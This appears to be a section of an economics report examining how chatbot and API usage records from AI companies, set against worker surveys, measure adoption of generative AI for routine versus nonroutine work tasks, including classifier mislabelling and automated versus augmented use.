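The middle term is closest to adoption, but the other two can easily hide it. The table shows two hypothetical tasks, each done by 1,000 workers.

| | Checking invoices | Planning an advertising campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who do the task | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share who use a chatbot for it | 40% | 20% |
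| Conversations per user each week | 2 | 10 |
| Conversations each week | 800 | 2,000 |

Twice as many people use a chatbot to check invoices as to plan campaigns, but campaign planning has two and a half times as many conversations. This could happen if users check a week's invoices in one or two batches but return to a campaign plan whenever they have a new idea. If they instead opened a new conversation for every invoice, the records would exaggerate adoption of the routine task. The negative correlation in the Claude data could therefore mean that repetitive tasks have fewer users, fewer conversations per user or fewer workers who do them.

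### What the classifier doesn't know about the user

Bick and colleagues raise the more basic objection that conversations in chat records are often matched to the wrong task. They compared records from three companies with their own survey of American workers, which asked about tasks from each worker's occupation. To do so, they sorted AI use into 332 kinds of work activity and calculated each activity's share of the total.

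| Sources compared | Ordinary correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Survey and OpenAI | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Survey and Anthropic | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Survey and Microsoft | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | 0.08 | 0.62 |

All the ordinary correlations are below 0.4, so even the companies' own records match only weakly. Bick and colleagues think much of the mismatch arises because an O*NET task usually combines an activity with its purpose in a particular job. If an economics professor asks a chatbot to analyse data for a paper, the right task is researching a topic in her field. A classifier given only the conversation may label it "analyse data to identify trends", which O*NET doesn't list for economics professors.

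Tasks with general names therefore include conversations from many different jobs. In OpenAI's records, 15.1% of use falls under editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers have an occupation for which O*NET lists this activity. In Anthropic's records, 16.7% of use falls under designing computer systems, compared with 2.0% in the survey.

Misclassified conversations could easily distort the ranking of routine tasks. Suppose 20 clerks each ask a chatbot to tidy up a standard letter and 10 professional editors each ask it to improve an article. If the classifier puts 15 of the clerks' requests under editing, the records will contain 25 conversations about editing and only 5 about standard letters. The routine task will look unpopular even though it accounted for two-thirds of the conversations, and the extra use will be counted under a task that a rater would probably consider more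 creative.

Errors can also make AI use look more routine than it is. For example, a manager's request that Claude arrange some figures in a table might be counted as data entry. But editing and designing computer systems are both fairly varied tasks, so the errors in the OpenAI and Anthropic data probably make AI use look less routine overall.

The objection weakens some of the findings about Claude more than others. The classifier may largely explain why use appears concentrated in a few tasks. In Anthropic's records, the ten largest of the 332 activities account for 46% of use, compared with 22% in the survey. The correlations with repetition are less vulnerable because they use ranks, on which the sources agree much better than on exact shares. A few oversized categories can't change a rank correlation much. But chat records underestimate many activities, and if many of those are routine,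 the errors could still produce a correlation as weak as −0.13.

The survey is imperfect too, because somebody who edits text all day could not say so unless editing was among the ten tasks shown for their occupation. Some of the differences are also real. Computing workers make up about 30% of respondents to Anthropic's survey of Claude users but 4% of American workers, so we would expect Claude's records to contain a lot of programming.

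The classifiers seem to recognise clerical work at least part of the time. Tasks from lower-paid jobs, including clerical ones, make up a smaller share of work conversations with Claude at night and at weekends, when most offices are closed. This pattern would be hard to explain if the labels had nothing to do with users' jobs.

### Do people hand over the whole task?

Somebody who asks a chatbot to explain an invoice hasn't handed over the task of checking it. Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user asks Claude to complete a task with little or no further input, as in "translate this document", and augmented if the user learns from Claude, works through several versions with it or asks it to check something.

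Google's ATLAS study matches 14.65 million interactions with its Gemini models to O*NET tasks, according to Axios' *Google* (2026). Google's *Understanding the AI economy* reports that nonroutine office and professional tasks, such as creative design, account for 65% of AI interactions at work but only 35% of tasks in the economy. On average, each of these tasks therefore attracts over three times as many interactions as other tasks do. This comparison is a poor test of the effect of routine, though, because the other tasks include physical work as well as routine office work.

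Users' intentions give a better comparison. TechInformed reports that in April 2026, users wanted to automate the task in more than a quarter of interactions about routine office tasks, compared with less than a tenth of those about nonroutine ones. For nonroutine tasks, they mostly wanted ideas, information, a partial draft or a review.

At these rates, if people had 300 conversations about nonroutine tasks and 100 about routine ones, they would try to hand over fewer than 30 of the nonroutine tasks and more than 25 of the routine ones. Routine tasks could then account for nearly half of attempted handovers but only a quarter of conversations.

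This supports one part of the argument from repetition, that a short task with a clear result is easier to hand over completely. It also helps explain why studies can disagree about whether people use AI for routine work, since some count every conversation and others count only automated ones. However, Google's method for classifying users' intentions is preliminary, and the data don't show whether the AI did the task well enough for anyone to use the result.

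### AI inside business software

Agarwal and colleagues give three possible reasons people seldom bring standardised tasks to Claude. Other software may already do them, AI may not be worth the cost, or firms may send them directly to an AI model instead of having somebody type them into a chatbot.

Firms do this through an application programming interface, or API, which lets one program send requests to another. An insurer's claims system, for example, can send each new letter to Claude, receive a summary and store it in the right file. Once a developer has built the connection, nobody needs to open a chatbot. Anthropic publishes separate figures for chats and for customers who use its API.

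| | Claude chats | API |
|---|---|---|
| Automated use, August 2025 | About 50% | 77% |
| Automated use, November 2025 | 45% | 75% |
| Computing tasks, mostly coding, November 2025 | 34% | 46% |

The August figures for automated use come from Anthropic's first study of its API customers. As expected, use through the API is more automated, because programs send the requests and often no person is there to discuss the answer. This would be true even if firms used the API only for varied and creative work, so the kinds of task are more informative than the automated share.

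Office and administrative tasks made up a larger share of API use than of chats in August 2025. In the January edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) reports that these tasks rose 3 percentage points between August and November, to 13% of API use. That is about a quarter of API use other than computing tasks. Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that businesses are automating routine back-office work, such as managing email, processing documents, updating customer records and scheduling.

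This is plausible, but Anthropic did not measure how routine the tasks were. "Office and administrative" is a category of occupations that includes some varied work. A better test would repeat the analysis by Agarwal and colleagues on the API data, using a routineness score without the item about automation. If firms mainly automate repetitive processes, the correlation with repetition should be higher than in chats, and perhaps positive.

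API records also give extra weight to repetition. A firm that sends 10,000 invoices a day through the API creates at least 10,000 records, whereas an employee who uploads a list of 100 invoices to a chatbot has one conversation. Counting each request is reasonable for measuring how much work AI does, but a few large customers with repetitive processes could account for much of the total, so the records can't show how many firms have automated routine work.

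In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reports that the automated share of API use had fallen sharply by February 2026. Over the same period, Claude Code grew to make up a large share of API use. It splits a programming job into many small requests, each counted separately. Programmers who work back and forth with it may have lowered the automated share, even if firms were automating as much office work as before.

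Growth in coding can also hide growth in office work. Suppose 46 of every 100 API records concern coding and 13 concern office tasks. If coding records double and nothing else changes, the office share falls from 13% to 9%, even though firms send as much office work to AI as before.

Two kinds of automated business process at least doubled their share of API use between November and February. One finds potential customers and drafts sales emails to them, and the other watches financial markets and suggests trades. Sales emails are probably repetitive work, but watching markets is harder to classify, because a program can repeat the same check every minute while the decision to trade still requires judgement. Automated help with payments and bills was also common in the API data.

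Google's figures can't show whether this pattern holds generally. ATLAS leaves out the content of paid API use, including use through Google's cloud service, as well as AI features in Google's office software, so it misses much of the AI that firms build into their own processes.

### Work that AI does without the worker

Anthropic built a measure of how much of each occupation's work Claude already does. A task counts as covered if a language model could speed it up and enough work-related use appears in Claude's records. Fully automated use gets full weight and augmented use gets half. An occupation's score also depends on how much time its workers spend on each task.

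| Occupation | Work covered by Claude | Workers in the American survey who use generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Computer programmers | 75% | 81% |
| Data entry keyers | 67% | 27% |

The two columns nearly match for programmers but differ widely for data entry keyers. The gap is also wide for customer service representatives. They rank second for coverage, largely because their main tasks increasingly appear in API use, but only 30% of them said in the survey that they use generative AI.

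Both sources could be right, because a task can count as covered once some firms have automated it, even if most people in the occupation work elsewhere and have never used AI. In firms that have automated it, the remaining workers may handle other cases and never deal with the AI. The coverage figure doesn't mean that Claude does 67% of the data entry in America. The figure also relies on the same classifier, which may mistake other people's work for data entry.

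Some routine text tasks also have low coverage. Authorising repeat prescriptions and sending the details to a pharmacy seems repetitive, and under one exposure rating, a language model alone could speed it up. But Anthropic had not seen Claude do it, and suggests that legal limits, special software or the need for human checks can delay such uses.

The table shows how different sources might record the same work at a hypothetical insurer that receives 1,000 letters a day. Ten clerks used to sort the letters by hand.

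| How the insurer now sorts its letters | AI users in a survey of the clerks | Chat records per day | API records per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each clerk opens a new chat for every letter | 10 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Each clerk pastes a day's letters into one chat | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The claims system sends every letter to an AI model | 0, if the clerks don't know | 0 | 1,000 |
| One clerk has a chatbot write a program that sorts them | 1 | 1, on the first day only | 0 |

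A classifier would probably label the single conversation in the last row as programming, so no source would show that generative AI had helped to automate a routine clerical task. Bick and colleagues treat their survey figures as a lower bound because some use, like that in the third row, goes unseen.

The difference between chats and API use fits the prediction that fixed procedures hold back workers more than employers. But the same difference would arise if employers gain more from repetition than workers do. Company records can't separate these explanations because they don't include how much freedom workers have.

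Surveys of firms can capture some AI use that workers overlook. TechInformed reports that in US Census Bureau data from late 2025 and early 2026, 16% of firms that used AI had replaced existing software or equipment with systems that include it, while only about 5% reported any change in employment. Older software therefore doesn't always stop a firm from adopting generative AI.
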